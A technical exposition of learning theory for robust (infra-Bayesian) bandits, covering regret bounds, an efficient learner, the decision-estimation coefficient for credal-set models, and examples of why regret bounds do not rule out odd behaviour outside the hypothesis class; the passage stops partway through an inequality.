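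up to logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with T except through logarithms. The number of arms doesn't appear, because IUCB only pulls arms that are optimal for some hypothesis. For ordinary linear bandits, the bound is of order m²√T, a factor of m worse than the best possible, and methods based on the DEC improve the dependence on dimension.

The parameters can make the bound very large. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor prescribes a patient's medicines every month, and one of three symptoms is too unpredictable to model. Here S = 1, R ≤ 12, m = 10 and k = 5, which gives a bound of about 4,600√T. If rewards span a range of 2, the bound falls below the largest possible regret, 2T, only after about 5 million months, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

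### Two parameters that no bound can ignore

S measures how sharply the solutions of the equations cut through the set $\mathcal D$ of possible mean outcomes. It is the largest number such that, for every arm and hypothesis, every solution p outside $\mathcal D$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{dist}(p,\mathcal D)\ge S\cdot\mathrm{dist}(p,K(x)).$$

If $\mathcal D$ is a disc of radius 1 and the solutions form a line at distance h from its centre, S is $\sqrt{1-h^2}$. This equals 1 for a line through the centre, 0.6 at h = 0.8 and 0.14 at h = 0.99. When the line barely crosses the disc, a small error in the line's position changes K(x) a lot, which is bad for the learner. Kosoy and Pathak show that when $\mathcal D$ is a ball, a possible outcome at distance e from the solutions of the true equations is at most (1 + 1/S)e away from K(x).

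The example with the vectors shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. Make the second outcome less informative by putting a small number δ in place of ½:

$$\mathbb E[s]=\delta\big(\mathbb E[r]-\langle\theta,x\rangle\big).$$

In the plane of r and s, this line is nearly parallel to the edge s = 0, and S is about δ. Suppose nature again gives reward ½, and sets s to 1 with the required probability, which is at most 1.5δ, and to 0 otherwise. With δ at one in a million, d = 100 and 100,000 rounds, the learner sees at least one s = 1 with probability at most 0.15 and finds an arm close to θ with probability at most 0.38. With probability at least 0.47 neither happens, so its expected regret is at least 23,000.

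The same argument works for any d. If T is $e^{d/8}/4$ and δ is 1/(6T), the expected regret is at least T/4. So no bound that is polynomial in d and grows like $T^p$ with p < 1 can hold for every δ. Lower bounds in Kosoy's thesis show that a power-law bound without R or S is impossible in general.

R measures how unevenly the equations respond to outcomes. With a single equation, we find the largest violation that any possible outcome causes for each arm and hypothesis, and R is the largest of these violations divided by the smallest. In an ordinary linear bandit with rewards in [−1, 1], the largest violation is 1 + |⟨θ, x⟩|, which lies between 1 and 2, so R is at most 2. Multiplying an arm's equation or a hypothesis by a constant doesn't change the bandit, so we can choose the constants that make R smallest. Even then, R is large if a parameter strongly affects the outcomes of one arm but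 barely affects those of another.

### When the regret is only logarithmic

Kosoy's thesis also gives a bound that grows like ln T for linear robust bandits with a positive gap. If the class also contains the ordinary bandits, a positive difference between the arms' worst cases isn't enough for a logarithmic bound, even though that difference, which is 0.1 for levers A and B, is the obvious analogue of the gap in an ordinary bandit.

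To see this, suppose a policy has regret of at most C ln T on the model with A in [0.4, 0.9] and B at 0.5, for some C ≥ 1. Nature may fix A's probability at ½ − Δ. Each pull of A then costs Δ, so the policy pulls it at most C ln T/Δ times on average. Compare this with the ordinary bandit in which A pays with probability ½ + Δ. The divergence between the two is at most 9Δ² per pull, or 9CΔ ln T in total. As in the proof of the Lai-Robbins bound, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality shows that the regret in the ordinary bandit is at least

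$$\frac\Delta4\,T^{\,1-9C\Delta}-C\ln T .$$

With Δ = 1/(18C), this is of order √T, although UCB has logarithmic regret on that bandit. So no policy has logarithmic regret both on the robust model and on every ordinary bandit.

The problem arises because A's interval contains values just below and just above 0.5. If even A's best case were Δ below the maximin value, as with the interval [0.2, 0.4], UCB's original count would apply, and the learner would pull A at most about 4 ln T/Δ² times. Readers of a logarithmic bound for robust bandits should check which gap it uses.

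### A learner that runs in polynomial time

IUCB's regret bound depends on the number of rounds and does not limit how much computation the algorithm needs. *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, a forum post about this work, says that no computationally efficient algorithm was known and suggests that nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for the case where the set of arms and the set of mean outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear, and the equations have the form Cy + Bx + d = 0.

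Their definition of efficiency requires a running time polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and regret of at most a polynomial factor times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed α > 0. Requiring only sublinear regret would be too weak, because any slow learner could achieve it by postponing its long computations until enough rounds have passed for their running time to be polynomial in T.

The algorithms track which vectors w = (1, x, y) have occurred on average, rather than tracking hypotheses. The vectors that satisfy the true equations form a subspace, and the learner approximates it with an ellipsoid that starts as a tiny ball and grows. Unlike the confidence ellipsoid in a linear bandit, this ellipsoid contains outcomes that look possible. A small ellipsoid is the optimistic guess, because fewer possible outcomes mean a better worst case. The learner may never discover the whole subspace,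 but it loses nothing by missing directions that nature never uses.

The simpler algorithm divides time into blocks of n rounds and pulls one arm throughout each block. It chooses an arm for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome, if there is one, and otherwise the arm with the highest worst-case reward inside the ellipsoid. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the block's reward was within about $1/\sqrt n$ per round of the maximin value. If it lies outside, the block's regret may be up to order n, but the learner then enlarges the ellipsoid, which can happen only about ln n times. The total regret is of order $n\ln n+T/\sqrt n$. Choosing n near $T^{2/3}$ minimizes this and gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

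Waiting for the end of the block is wasteful when the first few outcomes are already far outside the ellipsoid. The better algorithm uses the squared distance p(x, y) of (1, x, y) from the origin, scaled so that it equals 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. With high probability, every arm x and every possible outcome y satisfy

$$f^M(x)-r(x,y)\le c\sqrt{p(x,y)},$$

where c depends on S, the dimensions and ln T. The learner gives each arm the score

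$$U(x)=\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\big]$$

and pulls the arm with the highest. Since $c\sqrt p\le\lambda p+c^2/(4\lambda)$, every score is at least $f^M(x)-c^2/(4\lambda)$, and the highest is at least $V_M-c^2/(4\lambda)$. The arm x that the learner pulls therefore satisfies, for every y,

$$V_M-r(x,y)\le\lambda\,p(x,y)+\frac{c^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The learner applies this to the average outcome $\bar y$ of the n pulls in the current block so far and changes arms as soon as $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ reaches 1. One more outcome can't push this product above 4, so the learner loses at most $4\lambda+nc^2/(4\lambda)$ in a block of n pulls. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so there are about ln T blocks. The total loss is of order λ ln T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T gives regret of order √T up to logarithms.

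Picking an arm still means maximising a minimum. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves one quadratic maximisation problem with six constraints in any number of dimensions. The problem isn't convex, but in 2016 Daniel Bienstock published a polynomial-time method for such problems when the number of constraints is fixed.

The guarantee becomes informative only after many rounds. If the arms and outcomes are one-dimensional, S = 1, and the reward equals the outcome in [−1, 1], the explicit √T bound drops below the trivial bound of 2T after about 13 billion rounds. The $T^{2/3}$ bound does so after about 220 million. Most of the delay in the √T bound comes from setting λ = √T, which lets the learner run without knowing S. With λ = 20√T, the √T bound drops below 2T after about 40 million rounds.

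Kosoy and Pathak disclose that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved their bound from $T^{2/3}$ to √T, and that AI models drafted the appendix proofs under their direction. Given the inequality with c, the argument above is short enough to check by hand. That inequality depends on Azuma-Hoeffding, which keeps each block's average close to the true subspace, and on how S turns that distance into lost reward.

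No learner can improve on the √T rate. An ordinary linear bandit is a linear robust bandit whose outcome is the reward y and whose only equation is y = ⟨θ, x⟩, with S = 1. Nature may choose the ordinary bandit's reward distribution in every round, so a learner for the robust problem has the same regret on the ordinary one. The lower bound of order √T that Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved for ordinary linear bandits therefore also applies to linear robust bandits.

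### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that several modest generalisations are NP-hard, so they have no efficient learner unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. One such generalisation lets the mean outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball. This is inconvenient because a simplex is the natural choice when each outcome comes from a finite list, like the doctor's combinations of symptoms. Kosoy's general √T theorem covers simplices, so the forum post's guess was right for balls but wrong for the theorem's general setting. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, or if the equations may contain products of arm and outcome coordinates.

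A simplex of arms is easy, however, as long as the outcomes still fill a ball. Instead of pulling an arm in the interior, the learner can pick a corner at random, with probabilities that average to that arm. Whatever nature does at the corners, the average outcome satisfies the equations for the interior arm, so randomising guarantees at least as much as pulling the interior arm. The learner can therefore run Exp3 on the corners, and a simplex has only one more corner than it has dimensions.

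All these hardness results come from the hardness of *planning*, the problem of finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. We could use an efficient learner to plan efficiently by running it against a simulated nature that always gives the worst outcome for the chosen arm. The learner's regret per round goes to zero at a polynomial rate, so after polynomially many rounds at least one arm it has pulled is nearly optimal. Learning can still be computationally hard when planning is easy, as in a class that Kosoy and Pathak construct.

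## The decision-estimation coefficient for robust models

UCB, UCRL2 and IUCB each suit one kind of class, but claim (c) covers all classes at once. It depends on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which measures how much regret a learner must accept while it can't tell the true model from its current estimate. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin, 2021) introduced the DEC for ordinary models.

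### Regret against information

The DEC uses the *Hellinger distance* to measure how easily data tell two distributions apart. Its square is

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}.$$

Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and never exceeds 1. For levers that give seeds with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, it is about 0.051 per pull. If two distributions of rewards in [0,1] have means that differ by δ, their squared distance is at least δ²/2. (Some papers leave out the factor ½, which changes the constants in their bounds.)

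Let the *reference model* $\bar M$ be the learner's current estimate, and let p be a probability distribution over arms. The constrained DEC, from *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) by Foster, Golowich and Han, is

$$\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_{M\in H}\Big\{V_M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\;\Big|\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

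The maximum is taken only over models that look nearly the same as $\bar M$ when the learner draws its arms from $p$. The learner will soon detect a model that looks different, so regret under that model matters less. The DEC of a class is the value for the least favourable reference model $\bar M$.

The 2021 paper has no cut-off and instead subtracts γ times the squared distance from the regret. This is the *offset* DEC, in which γ is the price of information and not a discount factor:

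$$\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_{M\in H}\Big\{V_M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\Big\}.$$

### The coefficient of a two-armed bandit

Take all bandits with two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, and let both arms of the reference pay with probability ½. The learner pulls arm 1 with probability q. A model that changes the two probabilities by small amounts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ has squared distances of about $\delta_1^2/2$ and $\delta_2^2/2$, so it meets the constraint if

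$$q\,\delta_1^2+(1-q)\,\delta_2^2\le2\varepsilon^2.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gap between the arms is then at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The regret is the gap times the probability of pulling the worse arm, so the learner's largest regret is

$$\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{\max(q,1-q)}{\min(q,1-q)}}.$$

This is smallest at q = ½, where it equals √2 ε. At ε = 0.01, an even split has a regret of at most 0.014, but pulling one arm 90% of the time allows a regret of 0.042, because the rarely pulled arm could be much better without the learner detecting it. No other reference gives more than √2 ε, and for K equal arms the value is $\sqrt{2(K-1)}\,\varepsilon$.

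### From estimation to decisions

The *estimation-to-decisions* algorithm (E2D) is a learner that uses this calculation to choose arms. Before each round, an estimator produces a model $\hat M_t$ from the history. E2D then finds the distribution p that attains the minimum for the reference $\hat M_t$, and draws an arm from p.

The regret bound takes one line. With the offset version, the expected regret in round t is at most $\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(H)$ plus γ times the squared distance between $\hat M_t$ and the true model. If these distances add up to at most Est, then

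$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le T\,\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(H)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Est}.$$

For two arms, the offset DEC is at most 1/(2γ), and the best γ gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\,\mathrm{Est}}$. For a class of N models, a good estimator achieves Est ≤ ln N.

The DEC also gives a lower bound on regret. If ε² is about 1/T, T rounds of data can't reliably separate the reference from the models within the constraint, so the learner loses about $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ per round in at least one of these models. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives this double role as a reason to study the difficulty of a class together with the algorithms for it.

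The two bounds differ by the estimation term. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) points out that such bounds usually have the right dependence on T but can be loose in the dimension, partly because the lower bounds compare only two models at a time and so leave out the difficulty of estimation. With K arms, the lower bound has the correct order, √(KT). An estimator for all K-armed bandits has Est of order K ln T, so the upper bound is of order K√T up to logarithms, which is ten times too large for 100 arms.

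### What changes when models are robust

Appel and Kosoy keep this plan but have to change four of its parts.

With credal sets, distance has to be one-sided. If the learner believes that a lever gives seeds with probability 0.6, no amount of data of that kind will contradict the model [0.3, 1]. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is therefore

$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu),$$

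which is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. From 0.6 to [0.3, 1] the squared distance is 0. In the other direction it is 0.225, because the interval contains the value 1.

The regret term also changes, from $V_M-\mathbb E_p[f^M(a)]$ to $V_M-\mathbb E_p[f^{\bar M}(a)]$, which replaces the worst-case reward under M with the reward the learner expects. For example, suppose the class contains a robust model with lever A in [0.4, 0.9] and lever B at 0.5, and an ordinary bandit with A at 0.9 and B at 0.5. If the ordinary bandit is the reference, both models are at distance zero from it. Under the old regret term, pulling A has regret 0.1 in the robust model and pulling B has regret 0.4 in the ordinary one, so the learner does best by pulling A 80% of the time, and the DEC is 0.08 for every ε. This class would look unlearnable, although UCB learns it. Under the new term, pulling A has no positive regret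 in either model, because the learner expects 0.9 from it and the robust model guarantees only 0.5.

The hard cut-off at ε² has to go too. The version of E2D that goes with the constrained DEC gives no regret guarantee for models beyond the cut-off, and Appel and Kosoy could not adapt it. They replace the single model M with a weighting μ of models, whose weights add up to at most 1:

$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[V_M-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;\Big|\;\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

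This is the *fuzzy* DEC. A model at squared distance 2ε² can still have weight ½, so its regret is at most twice the DEC. The fuzzy DEC equals the offset DEC at the best price of information:

$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(H,\bar M)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big(\max\big(\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(H,\bar M),0\big)+\gamma\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

Appel and Kosoy also show that the least favourable reference can always be an ordinary model, with one distribution per arm.

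This makes the DEC easy to bound for all robust bandits with K arms. Let the reference have mean $m_i$ for arm i, and let M be a model whose best arm j guarantees $V_M=m_j+\delta$. Every distribution in M(j) has a mean of at least $V_M$, so the squared distance for arm j is at least δ²/2. The offset expression is then at most

$$m_j+\delta-\sum_ip_im_i-\frac{\gamma p_j\delta^2}{2}\;\le\;m_j-\sum_ip_im_i+\frac1{2\gamma p_j}.$$

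We can choose p so that the right-hand side is the same for every arm. Averaging it with weights $p_j$ then gives K/(2γ), so the fuzzy DEC is at most √(2K) ε, however wide the credal sets are. For two arms with estimates of 0.8 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this rule gives the arm with the lower estimate a probability of 0.14.

### An estimator that works like a betting market

The remaining change concerns the estimator. In the ordinary theory, an estimate close to the true model also predicts rewards well. With a one-sided distance, this is no longer true. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that the true model guarantees at least 0.7. If the arm always returns 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, the distance is zero, but the prediction is too high by 0.1 in every round. They therefore require two bounds, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

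$$\sum_t\mathbb E_{a\sim p_t}\big[D_H^2(\hat M_t(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\beta(T,\delta),\qquad\sum_t\mathbb E_{a\sim p_t}\big[f^{\hat M_t}(a)-f^{\theta_t}(a)\big]\le\alpha(T,\delta).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is what the environment does in round t, β bounds the *inaccuracy*, and α bounds the *optimism*. An estimator that predicts the average of past rewards can have large optimism. In the earlier example, where lever A's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4 after 1,000 of 5,000 rounds, the running average of its rewards stays inside [0.4, 0.9], so the inaccuracy is zero. But the predictions exceed the true probabilities by about 805 in total, and this total grows in proportion to the horizon.

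The estimator that Appel and Kosoy propose, the *robust universal estimator*, imitates a prediction market. Every model in a finite class has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the estimate. Suppose the odds of seeds are 0.6 and a bettor's model is [0.7, 1]. The closest value in the model is 0.7. The bettor's wealth changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(o)}{\hat M_t(a)(o)}}+D_H^2\big(\hat M_t(a)\to M(a)\big),$$

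where P is the closest distribution. This is 1.086 if seeds fall and 0.872 if they don't. At the market's own odds the bet is fair, since 0.6 × 1.086 + 0.4 × 0.872 = 1. If the true probability is 0.7, the bettor's wealth grows by about 1.6% per pull in the long run.

The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, whatever happens. No bettor can profit for ever, because it would end up with more than all the wealth. So if a model is true, the odds can't stay far from it for long. A further bettor, the pessimist, bets a small share of its wealth that rewards will be lower than the odds imply, which keeps optimism down in the same way. (A third kind, which bets on all outcomes equally, only prevents division by zero.) The resulting bounds are

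$$\beta(T,\delta)\le\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta},\qquad\alpha(T,\delta)\le\sqrt T\Big(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big).$$

For an infinite class with finitely many outcomes, the market needs a finite list of models such that every model in the class is close to one on the list. The market slightly widens the credal sets of the listed models, so that one of the widened models is certain to be true. For a finite-dimensional class, β is then of order the dimension times ln T.

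### The two theorems

For the upper bound, set $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta(T,\delta)/T}$. Appel and Kosoy prove that for every model M in the class,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\mathrm{E2D},M)\le2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(H)+\alpha(T,\delta)+2T\delta.$$

The proof splits each round's regret into $V_M-f^{\hat M_t}(a)$ and $f^{\hat M_t}(a)-f^{\theta_t}(a)$. If $d_t$ is the distance in round t, the fuzzy DEC bounds the first part by $(1+d_t^2/\varepsilon^2)\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon$. The squared distances sum to at most β = Tε², so the factors $1+d_t^2/\varepsilon^2$ sum to at most 2T. The second part sums to at most α, and the 2Tδ term accounts for the probability that either estimation bound fails.

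For 1,000 robust models with two levers, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, the E2D regret bound is about 2,080. The one-sided argument for UCB gives a bound of about 430 without an estimator, so E2D is useful mainly for classes where no simpler method works.

For the lower bound, suppose that $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(H)/\varepsilon^p$ goes to infinity as ε goes to 0, for some p between 0 and 1. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that for all large T

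$$\min_\pi\max_{M\in H}\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,M)\ge c\,T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_{\varepsilon'}(H),\qquad\varepsilon'=\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{T\ln T}}\Big)^{1/(1-p)}.$$

The proof is a change-of-measure argument that uses Hellinger distance instead of KL divergence. In each model, nature picks the distributions closest to the reference, so the learner sees nearly the same data under every model.

The exponent 1/(1 − p) makes ε′ much smaller than 1/√T, which weakens the bound. The table compares the two bounds for several rates at which the DEC might shrink, assuming that β is of order ln T and α of order √T, both up to logarithms. Except in the last row, it omits factors that grow more slowly than every power of T.

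| DEC shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | $T^{1/2}$ | none |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| 1/ln(1/ε) | T/ln T | T/ln T |

When Appel and Kosoy write that their bounds characterise power-law learnability, they mean that the bounds determine whether some algorithm has regret of order $T^q$ for some $q < 1$, but not the smallest such $q$. If the DEC shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the best exponent could be anywhere from ½ to ¾. Like the $T/\ln T$ example in the first section, the class in the last row is learnable only under the weaker definition.

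The positive half also needs an estimator whose inaccuracy and optimism grow no faster than T^c for some c < 1, and a class can be learnable without one. Suppose every seed carries one of infinitely many labels, whose probabilities are unknown. No estimator can predict the labels well for every model in the class, so β grows in proportion to T. UCB doesn't use the labels, so its regret is still of order √(T ln T).

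### Linear bandits and robust episodes

For linear robust bandits, let Z be the dimension of the hypotheses and W the number of equations. Appel and Kosoy bound the fuzzy DEC by

$$16\Big(\frac1S+1\Big)R\sqrt{WZ}\;\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon,$$

where S and R are the parameters that also appear in IUCB's bound. An estimator with β of order Z ln T supplies another factor of √Z, so the regret is of order $Z(1/S+1)R\sqrt{WT}$ up to logarithms. They give the earlier bound for IUCB as the same expression with Z² in place of Z, so for ten dimensions the new bound is ten times smaller.

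The other application is a robust Markov decision process with episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, where at every step nature chooses the distribution of the next state and reward from a credal set. Much earlier work on such processes assumes that each credal set is a ball around a known kind of centre and that the learner trains on the centres, for example in a simulator. Here the learner faces the adversarial process. Each round of the bandit is a whole episode, the arm is a policy for that episode, and the outcome is everything that happens in it. Comparing the learner with the best policy in hindsight would make regret exponential in H, as it did when an adversary controlled the transitions, but robust regret avoids this.

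Estimating every credal set would take far too much data, so Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a simpler one. For each state and step, the simpler process specifies one action and guarantees only that, if the learner takes it, the expected reward now plus the value of the next state is at least some number. It places no restriction on the other actions. If the environment satisfies the original process, it also satisfies the simpler one, and both processes have the same maximin value. The learner therefore only has to learn which actions guarantee which values. Over T episodes the regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithms, for processes in which nature can always keep the expected total reward at or below 1.

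The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, is $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. With H = 10, S = 10 and A = 5, the new bound is 707√T and the old one is $368\,T^{2/3}$, so the new one is smaller after 50 episodes. However, one of the old bound's factors of H is there because it allows larger total rewards. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller only after 50 million episodes, when both allow a regret of 0.1 per episode. The new bound drops below the trivial bound of T after 500,000 episodes, and the rescaled old bound does so after 50,000. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. With the constants in Appel and Kosoy's proofs, the new bound drops below T only after about 5.8 billion episodes.

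Appel and Kosoy don't claim that either algorithm is efficient, and E2D has to solve a minimax problem over the whole class in every round. For linear robust bandits, Kosoy and Pathak later found a polynomial-time learner when the sets of arms and outcomes are balls. For robust episodes, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret of order √T. They cite such an algorithm for two-player games, but it requires observing the opponent's actions, and the learner usually can't see nature's choices.

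### Is the infra-POMDP claim proved?

These theorems don't cover claim (d), that finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs are learnable. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, each round starts fresh under the same model, but an infra-POMDP carries its hidden state from one step to the next and never resets. Matolcsi credits the claim to Kosoy without giving a proof, and I found no written proof in a web search. That is weak evidence that none exists, because much of this work is in forum posts and comments that are easy to miss.

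The closest written result is in the Alignment Forum post *proofs theorem 4*, which shows that an infra-POMDP meeting certain regularity conditions unrolls into a belief function, or robust model, that need not be normalised. The proof shows that the conditions still hold after any number of steps, then checks each requirement for a belief function. The result means that infra-POMDPs can serve as hypotheses, but it doesn't show that any agent can learn them.

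The proof is short when the agent starts in a state, which we call home, that it can recognise whenever it returns. Since the process is communicating, some policy is certain to reach home from any state. Because credal sets are closed, there is a number n such that this policy gets home within n steps with probability at least ½ against every strategy of nature. Random actions match the policy's for n steps with probability $A^{-n}$, so an agent acting at random gets home in at most $2nA^n$ steps on average.

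The agent can then run trials of h steps from home, returning by a random walk after each one. In every trial, nature chooses from the same credal sets, starting from the same state, so some mixture of the finitely many deterministic h-step policies guarantees the maximin value of h steps. Exp3, with these policies as arms, earns nearly that much per trial on average. As h grows, the maximin value per step converges, because two trials with a walk between them make up one longer trial, and the walks take up a shrinking share of the time. If h grows slowly enough with the horizon, the regret per step goes to zero.

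If home looks like other states, the agent can't tell when a walk has ended there, and the argument fails for the same reason as the random-walk proof for ordinary POMDPs. A proof of the full claim has to solve this problem. It would still give learnability only in the weaker sense, because the ordinary communicating processes that UCRL2 learns are a special case and don't satisfy the stronger definition.

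## What a regret bound does not say about safety

A regret bound limits expected loss only in environments that the hypothesis class covers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy that easily meets such a bound but behaves absurdly in environments outside the class.

### A flaw that no bandit reveals

Suppose lever A always gives a portion of seeds and lever B never does, and the bird knows this. After every step a light flashes green or red, which does not affect the seeds. The bird's hypothesis class contains only bandits, so under every hypothesis the colour can depend only on the lever just pulled. Matolcsi's policy here is to pull B as long as the flashes have alternated between green and red, starting with green, and to pull A forever after the first break in the pattern.

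If the light is a fair coin, the pattern survives t flashes with probability $2^{-t}$, so the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)^t=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

which is about 0.0020 at γ = 0.999. Matolcsi names the fair coin as the worst bandit for this policy. A light that is green with probability 0.73 is slightly worse, because the pattern starts with green, but even then the bird pulls B only 2.15 times on average. The regret at γ = 0.999 is therefore at most 0.0022 in every bandit, and it goes to zero as γ tends to 1. By the definition of learnability, this policy learns the class.

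In an environment where the light alternates, the bird pulls B forever and its regret is 1 at every γ. More exploration wouldn't help, since the bird already knows that B is worthless. Noise in the light needn't help either. Matolcsi describes a version of the policy that tolerates some breaks in the pattern, and long sequences that fit this looser pattern are still vanishingly unlikely in any bandit.

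An alternating light is a two-state POMDP, so a learner for all finite-state communicating POMDPs can't have this flaw, but it can have another. Suppose the light is red in rounds whose number is *square-free* (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and green in the others (4, 8, 9, 12, 16 and so on). No finite-state model gives a long stretch of this sequence more than a tiny probability, so a policy can pull B for as long as it sees the sequence and still have vanishing regret on the whole class. The sequence follows a simple rule, so a real environment could produce it. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* presents this as a theoretical possibility and says that a real failure probably wouldn't look like it.

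### Which robust hypotheses remove the flaw

Robust models help if nature would gain from triggering the flaw. For the alternating pattern, consider the hypothesis that the light is green with a probability in [0.1, 0.9], which nature picks in each round. Whatever nature picks, two more flashes fit the pattern with probability at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the bird pulls B at most 10.5 times on average and its regret is at most 0.011 at γ = 0.999. The same argument works for every interval narrower than [0, 1], so none of these hypotheses removes the flaw.

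The interval [0, 1] does remove it. Nature can then alternate the colours with certainty, so the bird gets nothing when it could have had a portion in every round. A policy with this flaw can't learn a class that includes the hypothesis that the light may do anything.

This works only because the light doesn't affect the bird's reward. Matolcsi therefore makes the reward depend on the observations too. Lever A adds 0.25 to the reward and a green flash adds 0.75. Under the hypothesis [0, 1], nature minimizes the reward by always flashing red, which leaves a bird that pulls lever A with 0.25. If nature alternates red and green instead, the flawed bird loses the 0.25 from lever A but gets 0.375 from the green flashes. Tricking the bird therefore raises its reward, so the flawed policy has almost no robust regret on any robust bandit.

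The calculation changes for a hypothesis with memory, such as one where the light must be green in every odd round and may do anything in the others. Its maximin value is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Nature now loses nothing by alternating, and the flawed bird gets 0.375. The bird's regret is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, so it doesn't learn any class that contains this hypothesis.

For the square-free sequence, Matolcsi suggests a hypothesis that describes only part of the pattern. The light is green in every round divisible by 4 or 9, and nature controls the rest. This rule covers 33.3% of all rounds, while about 39.2% are not square-free. The table compares the maximin value of several such rules with the flawed bird's reward in the square-free environment, first with the rewards above and then with lever A worth 0.05 and a green flash worth 0.95. A rule removes the flaw if its value is higher than the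 flawed bird's reward.

| Light certainly green in rounds divisible by | Lever A worth 0.25 | Lever A worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| no number (nature controls every round) | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.288 |
| 4 or 9 | 0.500 | 0.367 |
| 4, 9 or 25 | 0.520 | 0.392 |
| *Reward of the flawed bird* | *0.294* | *0.372* |

If lever A is worth 0.25, the crude rule about multiples of 4 is enough. If it is worth 0.05, even Matolcsi's rule is not enough, and the class must also contain the rule with 25. So the smaller the loss from a mistake is relative to the agent's other rewards, the more of those rewards the agent's hypotheses must explain before the bound rules out the mistake.

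In Matolcsi's hot-stove story, an agent that has learned that the stove burns and then finds a coin that none of its hypotheses explains has already done better than its benchmark, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. A commenter objects that natural algorithms such as UCB would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. That is probably true of UCB, but it doesn't follow from the bound. The same commenter tried to state a stronger requirement, that the learner converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis, and then withdrew it. A vague hypothesis and a more precise version of it can both be true of the environment, and sometimes no single policy is optimal for both.

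### Bayes-optimal agents and false promises

Bayes-optimality rules out the first flaw if the levers have no effect on the light under any hypothesis, and at least one hypothesis gives nonzero probability to every finite sequence of colours. Replacing B with A then raises the expected reward after any history, so a Bayes-optimal bird never pulls B.

The guarantee no longer holds if the levers affect the light under some hypotheses. In Matolcsi's example, the observations spell out messages in Morse code. Suppose that from round n to round 2n the light repeats "pull B until round 2n, and I will stay green until round 4n". The messages start at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and all of them are false. Under hypothesis k, the k-th message is the first true one, and the prior gives this hypothesis weight $2^{-k}$.

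After any number of broken promises, the next message still has posterior probability ½ of being honest. With lever A worth 0.25, a green flash worth 0.75 and the light green half the time while it sends a message, obeying costs 0.25 a round now and gains 0.375 a round later with probability ½. Writing x for $\gamma^n$, the bird obeys if

$$\tfrac{3}{16}\,(x^2-x^4)>\tfrac14\,(x-x^2),$$

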